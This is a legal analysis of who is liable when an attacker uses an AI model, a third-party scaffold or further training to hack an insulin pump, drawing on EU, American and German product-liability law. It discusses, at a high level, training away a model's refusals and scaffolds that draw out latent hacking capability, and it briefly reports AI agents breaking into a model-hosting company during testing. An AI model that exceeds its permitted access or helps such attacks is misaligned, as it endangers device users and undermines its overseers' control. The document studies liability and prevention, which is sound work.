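Suppose the wearer's loss is €200,000 and the pump's maker pays all of it. Article 14 allows the maker to use national law to seek contributions from the model's producer and the tool builder, if they are also liable. If the tool builder is bankrupt, the remaining companies bear its share and the wearer is still fully compensated.

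National law also decides how large each share is. Technical evidence will not settle this if the attack needed both the model and the scaffold. The companies can agree the shares in advance, but no contract can limit what they owe the victim. If a producer's terms of use forbid hacking, they may help the producer recover money from a customer who broke them, but they do not affect the wearer's claim.

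Article 12(2) has a special rule for small software firms. If a tool builder integrates a small firm's model and agrees not to claim against that firm, the agreement is effective. The victim can still sue either company.

### Who is liable in the pump case

The attacker is liable in every variant for deliberately injuring the wearer, but under national law. The Directive imposes liability on manufacturers and others in the supply chain, and the attacker supplied nothing in the course of business. For the companies, the results are these:

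| Variant | Producer | Tool builder or trainer |
|---|---|---|
| A: larger token budget | Liable if the model lacked a safeguard people could expect and this caused the injury | Nobody in this role |
| B: scaffold drew out a latent capability | Liable on the same conditions | Liable for the whole agent if it supplied the model, otherwise only for a defective scaffold |
| B: scaffold supplied the attack | Not liable | Liable if the scaffold was defective and caused the injury |
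| C: training drew out a latent capability | Liable only if the released model was already defective | Probably liable if it supplied the altered model |
| C: training taught the capability | Not liable, unless an open licence counts as consent to the change | Probably liable if it supplied the altered model |

The last column assumes that the tool builder or trainer acted in the course of business. For variant C, it also assumes that the trainer either substantially modified the model or sold it under its own name, and that the altered model was defective and helped cause the injury.

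If the attacker did the training at home, no one becomes a new manufacturer. That leaves the wearer with the pump's maker and the original producer, and the producer has a good defence if the training taught the capability. The attacker may be impossible to find or have no money. Article 8(5) allows member states to compensate victims who cannot recover from anyone, but does not require them to.

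### Claims outside the Directive

Article 2(4) preserves contract and fault-based claims under national law. The wearer needs these claims to recover damages from the attacker or from a volunteer who published a scaffold, and a hospital needs them to recover its own losses.

According to Hacker and Holweg, the duty in such cases is to do whatever is possible and reasonable to prevent harm, given how much control one has over the system. A volunteer would probably breach this duty by publishing a working attack on a pump, but probably not by publishing a general-purpose scaffold. Automation alone does not excuse someone from liability. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that once Google knew of defamatory search suggestions its software had generated, it could be liable for them.

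In some countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, a victim can also sue over the breach of a statute that protects individuals. Hacker and Holweg think the AI Act clearly qualifies. Its duties on the most capable models are less certain to qualify, because the Act defines systemic risk by its significant impact on the Union market and its potential to spread at scale, and an attack on one pump fits that definition poorly.

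The claimant in a fault case usually has to prove the fault, which is hard when several companies contributed to a system and hold the records. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make this easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems* describes a July 2025 study that found both the withdrawn proposal and the new Product Liability Directive insufficient. The study recommended liability without fault for systems the AI Act classes as high-risk. A general-purpose model isn't automatically in that class, so even this rule might not have helped the wearer.

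Members of the European Parliament called for the AI Liability Directive's return in a debate on 22 October 2026. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the withdrawal on reluctant national governments and said the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive partly fill the gap. Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped to negotiate the AI Act, had objected in an earlier interview that its fines punish companies without compensating victims. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Socialists and Greens as wanting AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right considered the AI Act sufficient. But the centre-right was divided, and Axel Voss, a German conservative, called in the October debate for an international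 inspection regime with liability requirements.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. The Product Liability Directive already applies much the same personal injury rules to new AI models as to new chargers. Benifei's objection is stronger, because the AI Act gives victims no general right to compensation and the Directive excludes many of their losses.

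Van Sparrentak also wants a new law to cover the testing and development of AI, where the gap is clearer. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that several members of Parliament think people and businesses are not fully protected from harm caused by such experiments. Under Article 11(1)(a), a manufacturer is not liable for a product that it neither placed on the market nor put into service. A person injured by an unreleased model during a test may therefore have to prove fault.

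## Producer, tool builder or user under American law

In the United States, the wearer of the insulin pump has no statute like the Directive. The claim would rest mainly on state case law about physical goods that somebody changed or combined after the sale, such as a moulding machine, a meat grinder and the valves on a warship. Suing for negligence instead of product liability does not avoid these cases, because courts have often applied the same limits to both. The law differs between states, and most of the leading decisions below come from New York and California.

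### A hole in the safety gate

The rule that helps producers most comes from a lawsuit over a 1971 factory accident. Plastic Jewel Parts, a bead maker, had bought a plastic moulding machine that ran only while a safety gate covered the moulds. To mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord, the company cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window. The hand of a 17-year-old operator, Gerald Robinson, went through the hole and into the moulds. A jury put 40% of the liability on the machine's manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, and the rest on Plastic Jewel.

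New York's highest court dismissed the claim. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co*, Chief Judge Cooke (1980) held that a manufacturer is not liable if somebody else substantially alters a safe product after the sale and the alteration causes the injury. In his view, a manufacturer does not have to design a product that nobody can abuse. The court ruled this way even though Reed-Prentice knew what its customer was doing. Its representatives had seen machines with holes in their gates at the customer's plant, and the company had complained by letter.

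Judge Fuchsberg dissented and would have let the jury find Reed-Prentice negligent for supplying a machine that it knew the buyer would misuse. The machine could not do the buyer's work without the hole, and either of two changes, one costing $200 and the other $400 to $500, would have made the $28,000 machine safe.

A producer would compare a model's refusals with the safety gate in *Robinson*. Training the refusals away is then like cutting a hole in the gate, and under *Robinson* the producer is not liable, however foreseeable the change was. The comparison is much weaker for a scaffold. A tool builder that connects a model to a command line defeats no safety feature and uses the model as its producer intends, and a customer who buys more tokens does not alter the model at all. *Robinson* also protects a producer only if the product was safe when it left the manufacturer, so the producer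 first has to win the argument over whether the model was defective at release.

The same court later limited the rule. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (Abdus-Salaam, 2014), a farmer had removed a plastic shield from a post-hole digger because years of use had broken it. The exposed shaft caught a 16-year-old's jacket and tore off her arm. The court upheld a verdict of about $8.8 million because a jury could find that the shield itself was badly designed. Engineers knew that it sometimes hit the ground during digging but had not tested whether it would withstand this. Abdus-Salaam also noted that a manufacturer may be liable if it purposely builds a product to run without the safety feature.

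Claimants could use both points against the producer of an open-weight model. Refusals that disappear after a little training resemble a shield that breaks too early. The producer would answer that the shield wore out in ordinary use, whereas people remove refusals on purpose, and *Robinson* covers deliberate removal. This answer is good if the licence forbids removing refusals. It is less convincing if the licence permits any modification and the producer publishes instructions for further training, because the model then resembles a machine built to run without its guard.

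### The missing warning on a meat grinder

A claimant who loses on design may still win on warnings. Bowbeer and Killoran (1999) recount the facts of the leading case, *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*. Luis Liriano, aged 17, had worked at a grocery store for a week when he lost his hand and lower forearm in a meat grinder. Hobart had sold the grinder with a guard in or before 1961, and the store had removed the guard. From 1962 Hobart's new grinders carried a warning not to remove the guard, but this older one had none.

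In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals held that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn about a modification even if *Robinson* protects its design. The reasons for not requiring a design that nobody can modify apply less strongly to warnings. The federal appeals court that had referred the question then held that even an obvious danger may call for a warning, because users can learn from a label that a safer way exists. It also let the jury infer that the missing label had caused the accident, unless Hobart showed otherwise.

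Bowbeer and Killoran object that such rulings encourage too many warnings about obvious hazards. They also point out that Liriano could not read English, so a label might have made no difference. Bowbeer was a lawyer for the manufacturer 3M, but their point about causation is sound, and it is even stronger in the pump case.

A warning about a model is useful if its reader wants to avoid harm. A producer could tell tool builders that larger token budgets make its model better at breaking into devices, and that an agent should ask a person before sending commands to medical equipment. This could help a tool builder keep its agent from disabling a pump by mistake. The injured person does not have to be the reader. In a later case on the New York Courts website, an appellate court recognised that the duty to warn extends to anyone whom a missing warning foreseeably puts at risk.

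In the pump case, however, a warning would not have stopped the attacker, so the wearer would have to argue that the producer should have warned the pump's maker or hospitals, and that they would have acted in time. If the producer learned of the danger only after March, that argument depends on a separate duty to warn after the sale.

### The model as a component

Section 5 of the Restatement (Third) deals with companies that supply parts for other companies' products. The supplier is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

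- the component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm;
- the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

The law firm Faegre Drinker's blog post *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn* adds that, under the official comments, a supplier generally has to warn only about its own product's risks, not those of the systems that include it.

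A California case from 1983, *DeLeon v. Commercial Manufacturing & Supply Co.*, illustrates participation. The Supreme Court of California recounted it in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012). A factory worker was cleaning a bin when her arm caught in a rotating shaft above it. The bin's manufacturer had not made the shaft, but it had designed the bin for that spot, and its designer had visited the site without noticing the shaft. The appeals court held that a jury could find the bin's design defective.

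A model inside another company's agent looks like a component. Its producer cannot study every agent that customers might build, and selling access and publishing instructions for connecting tools does not by itself count as helping to design those agents. A producer whose engineers help a customer build an agent for hospital equipment is in much the same position as the bin's manufacturer.

But section 5 does not protect the producer if the model itself is defective, for instance because nobody trained it to refuse to attack a medical device. The producer is then liable even though another company built the agent. The Supreme Court of California also left open whether the defence covers only interchangeable parts with many uses. A general-purpose model has many uses, but it is hardly interchangeable if weaker models fail in the same scaffold.

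### Parts that somebody else adds

Third parties often add scaffolds to finished models, and the closest legal cases concern asbestos. Patrick O'Neil supervised repairs in the engine and boiler rooms of an aircraft carrier from 1965 to 1967. Nearly 40 years later he developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by asbestos. His family sued Crane and Warren, which had supplied the ship's valves and pumps at least 20 years before he came aboard. The asbestos dust had come from insulation and replacement parts that other companies made and the Navy installed.

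The Supreme Court of California rejected both the strict liability and negligence claims. A manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use. A manufacturer is not liable merely because it could foresee the combination. The court reasoned that otherwise makers of matches would have to warn about dynamite.

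Four years later, Crane lost in New York. In *Matter of New York City Asbestos Litig*, Abdus-Salaam (2016) held that a manufacturer must warn about the dangers of foreseeably combining its product with another company's if its own product needs the other to work as intended. The need may be economic as well as mechanical. Crane's drawings had specified asbestos parts, and it had marketed its own asbestos sheet for making replacements.

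In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court took a similar position. Two Navy veterans had developed cancer after working near pumps, blowers and turbines that needed asbestos to function but that the manufacturers had often delivered without it. The Court compared three approaches and chose the middle one. Its decision binds courts only in maritime cases, but the comparison is also useful for scaffolds.

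| Approach | When the manufacturer must warn about an added part | Result for a third party's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | Whenever it could foresee the combination | The producer must nearly always warn |
| Required part (*DeVries*) | Only if its product requires the part, it has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous for its intended uses, and it has no reason to think users will realise this | The producer may have to warn if it sells the model for work as an agent |
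| Bare-metal defence | Only if it made, sold, distributed or installed the part | The producer need not warn |

A model sold to work as an agent needs a scaffold, but the scaffold doesn't have to be particularly dangerous, whereas the equipment in *DeVries* needed asbestos. The combination must also be dangerous when used as intended, and disabling somebody's pump is not an intended use. The middle approach would therefore help a person hurt by an agent's mistake in ordinary work more than it would help the victim of an attack.

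The wearer has a better argument under the exception in *O'Neil* for a product that contributes substantially to the harm. The Supreme Court of California illustrated the exception with an earlier case about power tools for grinding metal. The tools worked only with abrasive discs, and the discs were dangerous only when the tools powered them, so the toolmakers had to warn about the toxic dust. The hypothetical results of the replacement test described earlier are similar, because most of the successes needed both the released model and the third party's scaffold.

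The comparison has limits, because the grinding tools produced dust whenever anyone used them properly, while most agents do harmless work. If the scaffold contains a finished attack, the producer is in the same position as the valve makers, since the danger comes entirely from someone else's product.

### When a criminal uses the product

A producer whose product was used in a deliberate attack, rather than in an accident like these, would cite *Port Authority v. Arcadian*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1999. The terrorists who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 had made their explosive partly from fertiliser. The building's owner sued the fertiliser makers, arguing that they could have made their products harder to turn into a bomb. The court upheld the dismissal because the fertiliser was not dangerous by itself, the bombers had combined it with other materials, and a few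 earlier incidents did not make such an attack foreseeable enough. The court also found that the bombers' crime had broken the causal link between the makers' conduct and the harm.

American courts ask two questions about causation. Cause in fact concerns whether the injury would have happened anyway, for instance because the attacker could have used another producer's model. Proximate cause concerns whether the defendant's failing is connected closely enough to the harm to justify liability. A deliberate crime by somebody else often breaks that connection, but section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts makes an exception if the defendant's conduct was negligent because it made such a crime likely. For example, a landlord who leaves the lock on a tenant's door broken may still be liable for harm caused by a burglar.

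The exception fits the pump case well. Producers train models to refuse to help with attacks, and watch for suspicious accounts, because people may try to use the models for crime. This producer's own hacking tests show that it had considered the danger. It also had better notice than the fertiliser makers, because Anthropic had already reported the espionage campaign of 2025. *Arcadian* remains a good precedent for a producer whose model contributed only a minor part of the attack.

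Recent suits over pistols are a closer comparison than fertiliser. A small part, often called a switch, makes certain Glock pistols fire automatically. Chicago sued Glock in 2024, and New Jersey and Minnesota followed that December. They allege that the company has long known how easily criminals convert its pistols and could have changed the design. An open-weight model that becomes dangerous after a little training raises a similar issue if the producer knows that such changes are common and could have made them harder.

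But the gun suits rely partly on public nuisance law and on state statutes about consumer protection or the gun industry, and they have to overcome a 2005 federal law that shields gun makers from many claims over crimes committed with guns. AI producers have no such federal shield, but a person hurt by a model cannot use the gun-industry statutes. A win against Glock might therefore help the wearer only a little.

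A supplier can also be negligent in choosing whom it supplies. Negligent entrustment, the rule Fuchsberg wanted to apply to the moulding machine, means handing over something dangerous while knowing, or having strong reason to know, that the recipient will misuse it. The classic example is giving a loaded gun to a child. The rule would apply if the producer's own monitoring had flagged the attacker's account and the producer kept serving it. It would rarely apply to the publisher of open weights, who usually does not know who downloads them.

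### Negligence or strict liability

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, defends negligence as the main basis for claims against developers of foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models. Negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to these developers under existing law. It also covers harms that product liability may miss, because product liability usually depends on a commercial sale or distribution. Ramakrishnan's examples include stolen models, models that a company uses only internally, and many open-source releases. An American harmed by a free open-weight model may therefore need a negligence claim, whereas a European could probably use the Directive.

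Ramakrishnan's other main argument is that a producer that had to pay for every misuse of a skill might withhold it from defenders too. A model that finds software flaws can help hospitals and pump makers repair them, but the producer earns only part of the value of that help. A court deciding a negligence case can take those benefits to outsiders into account.

Ramakrishnan accepts that the argument is limited because negligence law gives little protection against purely financial or emotional harm. A customer defrauded by an AI sales agent may therefore have no claim. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts fill this gap by borrowing from the law on intentional wrongs and crimes. The pump's wearer does not need that change because the injury was physical.

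The wearer's other difficulty is the cost of proving carelessness. Ramakrishnan's proposal could help by letting a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone if the model clearly malfunctioned or behaved much as a person does in committing a crime. Sending commands that cut off somebody's insulin comes close to the second condition. But courts have not adopted this proposal as general law, and the producer would object that a model doing what its user asks has not malfunctioned.

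In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Gabriel Weil favors strict liability for advanced AI, like the liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. In a negligence case, the claimant has to identify a precaution that the company should have taken. Weil worries that the gravest risks may remain even after a company has taken every known precaution. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for the harm anyway, which gives it a reason to look for new precautions or delay the release.

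For latent capabilities, the choice matters most if no known method would have found the danger. A careful producer then pays under strict liability but not under negligence. If the producer simply did not look, the wearer can often win under either rule. The cases between these two depend on cost, which American courts weigh openly. A precaution is worth taking if:

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

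Suppose a more thorough test, and the safeguard it would lead to, cost $100,000. Without them, there is a 10% chance that attackers will injure ten people, causing $200,000 of harm to each. The expected harm is 0.1 × 10 × $200,000 = $200,000, so leaving out the test is careless. If the chance is only 1%, the expected harm falls to $20,000 and the producer has a good defence. The European development-risk defence probably does not take cost into account in this way.

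Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Rane would counter this by having courts presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour. Developers could rebut the presumption by publishing studies of how their models behave and letting independent testers try them on representative uses. Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability rules can solve the problem, and calls for regulators or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance. Such checks would be especially useful for latent capabilities, because a producer that avoids testing with large token budgets also avoids creating the most damaging records.

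### Courts and legislators in December 2026

According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death, a federal court in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss the claims and was willing to treat the chatbot app as a product. The companies agreed to settle that case and four related ones in January 2026, so the ruling has little weight as precedent.

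In August 2025, a teenager's parents sued OpenAI in California state court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide (*Raine v. OpenAI*). Plaintiffs filed at least seven more suits against OpenAI in California on one day that November.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case that a young woman, K.G.M., brought over the design of their social media platforms. The judge had earlier rejected strict product liability claims in that litigation, so the verdict does not classify software as a product, but it supports Ramakrishnan's view that negligence law can still apply to harmful software design.

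None of these cases involves a capability that appeared only after release. The chatbot suits are mostly about what a hosted model told a vulnerable user, and the model's producer could have tested for that directly. A judge in the pump case would therefore have to reason from the older decisions about machines, valves and crime.

Legislators have also concentrated on chatbots. California, for example, lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. A broader California law stops defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, which are the main issues in the pump case.

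The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would create a federal right to sue AI developers on product liability principles. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, has been working since 2024 on principles of civil liability for AI. The principles will not bind any court, but judges have often followed the Institute's work.

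### The pump case in an American court

If several parties are at fault, an American jury usually assigns each a percentage of the blame, and the percentages are hard to predict. Jurors assigned 5% to Hobart and 95% to the grocery store. In the New York asbestos litigation, one jury put 99% of the liability on Crane and another put 4%. In a suit over Tesla's Autopilot, jurors put about a third of the blame on Tesla and the rest on the driver, although Rane cites the case as one in which they did not accept the company's attempt to blame the driver.

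The percentages of fault can determine how much the victim receives. In New York, a defendant with half the fault or less generally pays only its own share of losses such as pain and suffering, unless it was reckless. If the wearer's pain and suffering come to $1 million and the producer's share is 20%, the producer pays $200,000 of that sum. The wearer may never recover the attacker's share, whereas under the Directive any liable company would owe the full compensation.

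The attacker is liable in all three variants for deliberately injuring the wearer. The position of the companies varies.

In variant A, nobody changed the model or added anything to it, so *Robinson*, section 5 and *O'Neil* do not help the producer. In California, whether the producer owed the wearer a duty of care depends on factors including foreseeability, the closeness of the connection and the burden of taking care. This producer was running the model during the attack, whereas the valve makers had lost control of their products decades before O'Neil fell ill. The wearer should be able to take the case to a jury. The producer will probably lose if a limit on long runs or closer monitoring would have stopped the attack at reasonable cost. It would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable if a cheap test at the attacker's budget would have revealed it.

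In variant B, the wearer has a harder case against the producer. If the scaffold only drew out a latent capability, the model contributed substantially to the harm and *O'Neil* does not bar the claim. The wearer still has to show that the attacker would not have succeeded with another model, and that either releasing the weights was careless or the model was defective at release. A court could easily decide either way. If the scaffold supplied the attack, the producer should win. The tool builder is then the better defendant, since it would struggle to argue that an attack on a medical device was an unforeseeable use of software written for that purpose. The builder of a general-purpose scaffold is in a much stronger position, unless it ignored signs that this customer was planning a crime.

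The producer's position is strongest in variant C. If the further training taught the model the capability, *Robinson* should defeat a design claim, and a warning would not have deterred the attacker. If a little training was enough to draw out a capability already in the released weights, the wearer can cite *Hoover* to argue that the safeguards were too fragile from the start. That might persuade a court to let a jury decide, particularly if the producer had encouraged users to retrain the model. A company that did the training and supplied the retrained model would be a more promising defendant, because it chose the specialist data and could have tested what the model learned.

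## What the producer owes once the capability is known

A producer that was blameless when it released a model in March can still be liable in December. Once it knows what the model can do, it decides every day whether to keep supplying it unchanged, and the wearer of the insulin pump can sue over those later decisions. The wearer doesn't have to show that a better test in March would have found the capability, only that the producer knew about it by November, did too little, and could have prevented the injury by doing more. The producer's knowledge also weakens two of its usual arguments, that the danger was unforeseeable and that the attacker's crime was a surprise.

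### The American duty to warn after sale

Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) makes a commercial seller liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after the sale, if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. In *DeSantis v. Frick*, a Pennsylvania appeal from 1999, Judge Lally-Green sets out the four conditions, all of which must be met:

1. the seller is aware, or ought to be aware, of a substantial risk that its product will hurt people or damage property;
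2. the seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk;
3. a warning can reach those people, and they can act on it;
4. the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

*Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), decided by the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire, shows how a judge applies them. In July 2006 Roderick Jenks fell from the back of a golf car at a racetrack and was seriously injured. Textron, the car's maker, had put its only warning about riding there on the dashboard. Three years before the accident, a lawyer for the family of someone killed in a similar fall had written to Textron asking for a warning on the back. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for details but apparently told nobody else in the company. There was also evidence that Textron knew which dealer owned the car. The court predicted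 that New Hampshire would adopt section 10 and let the claim go ahead. It cited more than a dozen decisions from other courts that recognise a duty to warn after sale.

An AI producer may, for instance, receive an email from a security researcher who has seen its model break into medical devices with a new scaffold. If the support desk files the email and the safety team never reads it, the producer will struggle to argue that it did not know about the capability.

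A producer cannot safely remain ignorant by not looking, because the first condition includes what a seller should have known. New Jersey takes the same approach. *After The Sale*, an article by the law firm Riker, quotes a ruling by the state's Supreme Court that later knowledge, "both actual and constructive" (constructive knowledge is what a company ought to have known), may oblige a manufacturer to notify its customers. But the state's product liability statute protects a manufacturer that gives an adequate warning of a danger discovered after the product left its control.

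In *DeSantis*, Pennsylvania's appeal court refused to adopt section 10. A valve on an industrial freezer sold in 1964 had ruptured in 1993, releasing ammonia that killed a worker. By then the industry had developed two devices that would have made the rupture much less likely, but the manufacturer had not told its old customers about them. The court held that strict liability in Pennsylvania requires a defect that existed at the time of sale, so a manufacturer need not tell customers about later improvements. But the state's Supreme Court had already required a helicopter manufacturer to warn about an engine part that was defective when sold, although the defect was discovered only later.

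A latent capability is like the helicopter part if the model already lacked a safeguard in March that it should have had, because the producer only learned of the problem later. If the model was acceptably safe in March and a new scaffold made it dangerous, the producer can cite the freezer case.

The second and third conditions are hard to apply in the pump case because the attacker already knows of the danger and wants to use it. The people who could act on a warning are pump makers and hospitals. Section 10's phrase "those to whom a warning might be provided" is broad enough to include them, though the decided cases mostly concern buyers and owners. The wearer would still have to prove that the pump maker, if warned, would have acted in time.

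American law rarely requires a seller to do more than warn. Under section 11 of the same Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the law required the recall, or if the seller began one and carried it out carelessly. This limit matters less for a hosted model. Its producer is still supplying the service, so a court can ask under ordinary negligence law whether the producer was careless to continue.

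### The motorcycle fairing

German law also requires manufacturers to look for dangers after a sale. *Rückruf- und Warnpflichten des Warenherstellers* (Schwenzer, 1987) traces the duty to a 1940 judgment about taxis that a dealer had assembled from American parts. The dealer could not have known that the brakes were badly designed until customers complained. From then on, the court held, the dealer had to do everything that could reasonably be expected to avert the danger. In 1981 the Federal Court of Justice required manufacturers of mass-produced goods to watch for unknown harmful effects and keep up with science and technology. They owe this duty to the general public, so the pump's wearer can rely on it without having bought anything from the producer. Liability for breaching the duty requires fault and exists alongside liability under the Directive.

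The decision most relevant to scaffolds dates from 9 December 1986. Klinger (1998) recounts in *Die Produktbeobachtungspflicht bezüglich Fremdzubehörteilen* that a man was riding a Honda Gold Wing at 140 to 150 km/h on a dry motorway when it skidded into the central barrier, killing him. Honda had neither made nor sold the motorcycle's handlebar fairing, a cover that deflects the wind. At high speed the fairing reduced the front wheel's grip. The rider's parents argued that Honda and its German sales company should have warned riders.

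The Federal Court of Justice placed the main responsibility on the fairing's maker. But the motorcycle contributed to the danger too, so its manufacturer also had to monitor other companies' accessories if they were:

- necessary for using the product;
- ones the product was designed to take;
- in common use with it.

A manufacturer with specific grounds for suspicion may even have to test the accessory itself. The car industry objected that nobody could survey the whole accessory market. Klinger agrees that nobody could and treats the three categories as the limit of the duty.

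The ruling also bound Honda's German sales company, because it was the foreign manufacturer's only representative in the country. A German subsidiary that markets an American or Chinese producer's model could be bound for the same reason.

### Is a scaffold an accessory?

A third party's scaffold fits Klinger's definition of an accessory, which covers anything people use with the main product that did not come with it. A model needs some scaffold to act, but that doesn't make every scaffold necessary. The producer should expect to monitor scaffolds that are necessary, that its own instructions mention, or that many customers use. A scaffold that a stranger published last week and forty people have downloaded fits none of these categories. The producer would have to examine it only after a specific warning sign, such as a credible report that it helps the model attack medical devices.

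The comparison is imperfect because the fairing endangered a rider who was using the motorcycle normally, while the scaffold in the pump case helps a criminal. German manufacturers must consider misuse that is not too remote, but a court might not extend that duty to a deliberate attack. The producer's own hacking tests would again help the wearer on this point.

There are also more scaffolds than fairings, and they change faster, so the car industry's objection is stronger here. But scaffolds are much cheaper to check. A motorcycle maker has to buy a fairing, fit it and ride at high speed, whereas an AI producer can download a scaffold and run it automatically. At AISI's average price for long hacking runs, testing one new scaffold a week on one dangerous task, with 100 runs each time, would cost about $52,000 a year, plus staff, which a large producer could hardly call unreasonable.

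### When a warning is not enough

German lawyers have long disagreed about when a manufacturer must do more than warn customers. Schwenzer argues that this depends on whether the manufacturer was at fault when it released the product. If nobody could have known of the danger at the time, a warning is enough, because the buyer can stop using the product. If the manufacturer designed or made the product carelessly, it must remove the danger. Otherwise it could save money on design and shift the risk to its customers by warning them afterwards.

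Klinger looks at who is in danger. A warning protects a product's users but not bystanders, so a recall may be necessary if bystanders are at risk. This test suits the pump case better because Schwenzer's argument works only if the user wants to avoid the harm, and here the user is the attacker. A German court therefore has good reason to require the producer of a hosted model to restrict it, even if the capability was undiscoverable in March.

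How quickly the producer must act depends on how certain and how serious the danger is, how many people it threatens and how likely each measure is to work. The more serious the possible harm, the less evidence is needed before the producer must act. If a credible report describes an attack on a device that keeps somebody alive, the producer should probably restrict requests related to the attack while it checks the report.

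### Missing updates and recalls under the Directive

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a producer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect arose after release. Article 11(2)(c) removes this defence if the defect is due to a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety" and supplying them was within the manufacturer's control. Suppose a model met the safety standard in March and fell below it only when a new scaffold appeared in October. The producer could not use the defence if the model fell below the standard for lack of such an update. For a hosted model, the update could be a new filter, more training to refuse attacks or a lower limit on unsupervised runs. The directive's articles do not, however, order manufacturers to monitor their products or supply updates.

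Producers often let customers keep using an old version of a hosted model after releasing a new one, because switching could disrupt customers' software. An attacker will choose whichever version lacks the fix. Under Article 7(3), the old version is not defective merely because a better one exists. But if the old version needed the fix to remain safe, the producer cannot defend itself by pointing to the fix in the new version, because it could have updated or retired the old one.

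Under Article 7(2)(g), a court assessing whether a product is defective must also consider any recall or other safety intervention by an authority or by a company in the supply chain. If the producer withdraws the model in January, after the injury, the wearer can cite the withdrawal as evidence that the model was unsafe in December. That gives producers some reason to hesitate before withdrawing a model. But a recall is only one of many circumstances the court weighs, and a producer that leaves a dangerous model running risks further injuries and a much worse record. American claimants also try to use later safety measures as evidence, and the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire noted that Textron began putting warnings on the back of its golf cars in 2008. However, federal rules of evidence generally bar the use at trial of measures taken after an injury to prove negligence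 or a defect.

The European Commission's Code of Practice also requires signatories whose models pose a systemic risk to monitor those models after release, for instance by following public leaderboards, software repositories and forums. They must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The first report is due within 10 days of learning that a model was involved in a death, or 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

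A report about the pump would come too late to help the injured wearer, but it could protect others. If someone else were injured later, the report would be useful evidence in that person's case because it would establish when the producer knew. A late report would not by itself make the producer liable to the first wearer, who was injured before the report was due.

### What a producer can do

Goemans and colleagues recommend that producers share information about how attackers use AI and reassess released models whenever new techniques appear. A producer's options after a reassessment depend on whether it still runs the model.

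| Measure | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Watch benchmarks and public code | Possible | Possible |
| Retest with new scaffolds | Possible | Possible |
| Add refusals or filters | Reaches every user at once | Reaches only people who install the new version |
| Cap the token budget | Possible, but users can split a task between runs | Impossible |
| Limit who has access | Possible at any time | Possible only for future downloads |
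| Withdraw the model | Ends all access | Leaves existing copies in use |

A token cap is quick to introduce but rarely removes the danger. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was still making progress on simulated network attacks when its runs reached the 100-million-token limit. A lower cap would have stopped the longest attacks, but also equally long legitimate work. A producer could reserve the higher cap for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

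Limiting access before a general release is easier than withdrawing it afterwards. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to get a head start on finding and repairing flaws in their own software. The version that the AI Security Institute tried completed an average of 22 of 32 steps on a test network, against 16 for the next best model. Epoch AI expects that if everyone had such capabilities, developers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

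How much harm it prevented is uncertain. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and caused no catastrophe when it was released. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that the version Anthropic supplied in April was much better at exploiting flaws.

A restricted release also makes later duties easier to fulfil, because the producer knows who has the model, can warn them and can end their access. But the restriction is evidence that the producer considered the model dangerous. If the producer later gave everyone access without new safeguards and somebody was hurt, it would find it very hard to explain why the danger no longer mattered.

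### Weights that nobody can recall

The producer of an open-weight model has fewer duties after release because it can do less. It can stop distributing the file, publish a safer version, and warn pump makers, hospitals and the authorities. Section 10 requires that the producer be able to identify the people who downloaded the model, which it often cannot do, and an attacker would ignore a warning anyway. If the producer's control ended when it released the weights, Article 11(2)(c) does not apply either.

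Companies that rent out computers might still help, since many people run open weights on rented machines. Goemans and colleagues suggest inspecting records only when signs of dangerous content coincide with an unusual surge in computing. They doubt this would be practical because of privacy law, cost and the possibility that heavy computing will become too common to stand out. An attacker with a suitable computer at home would avoid these checks.

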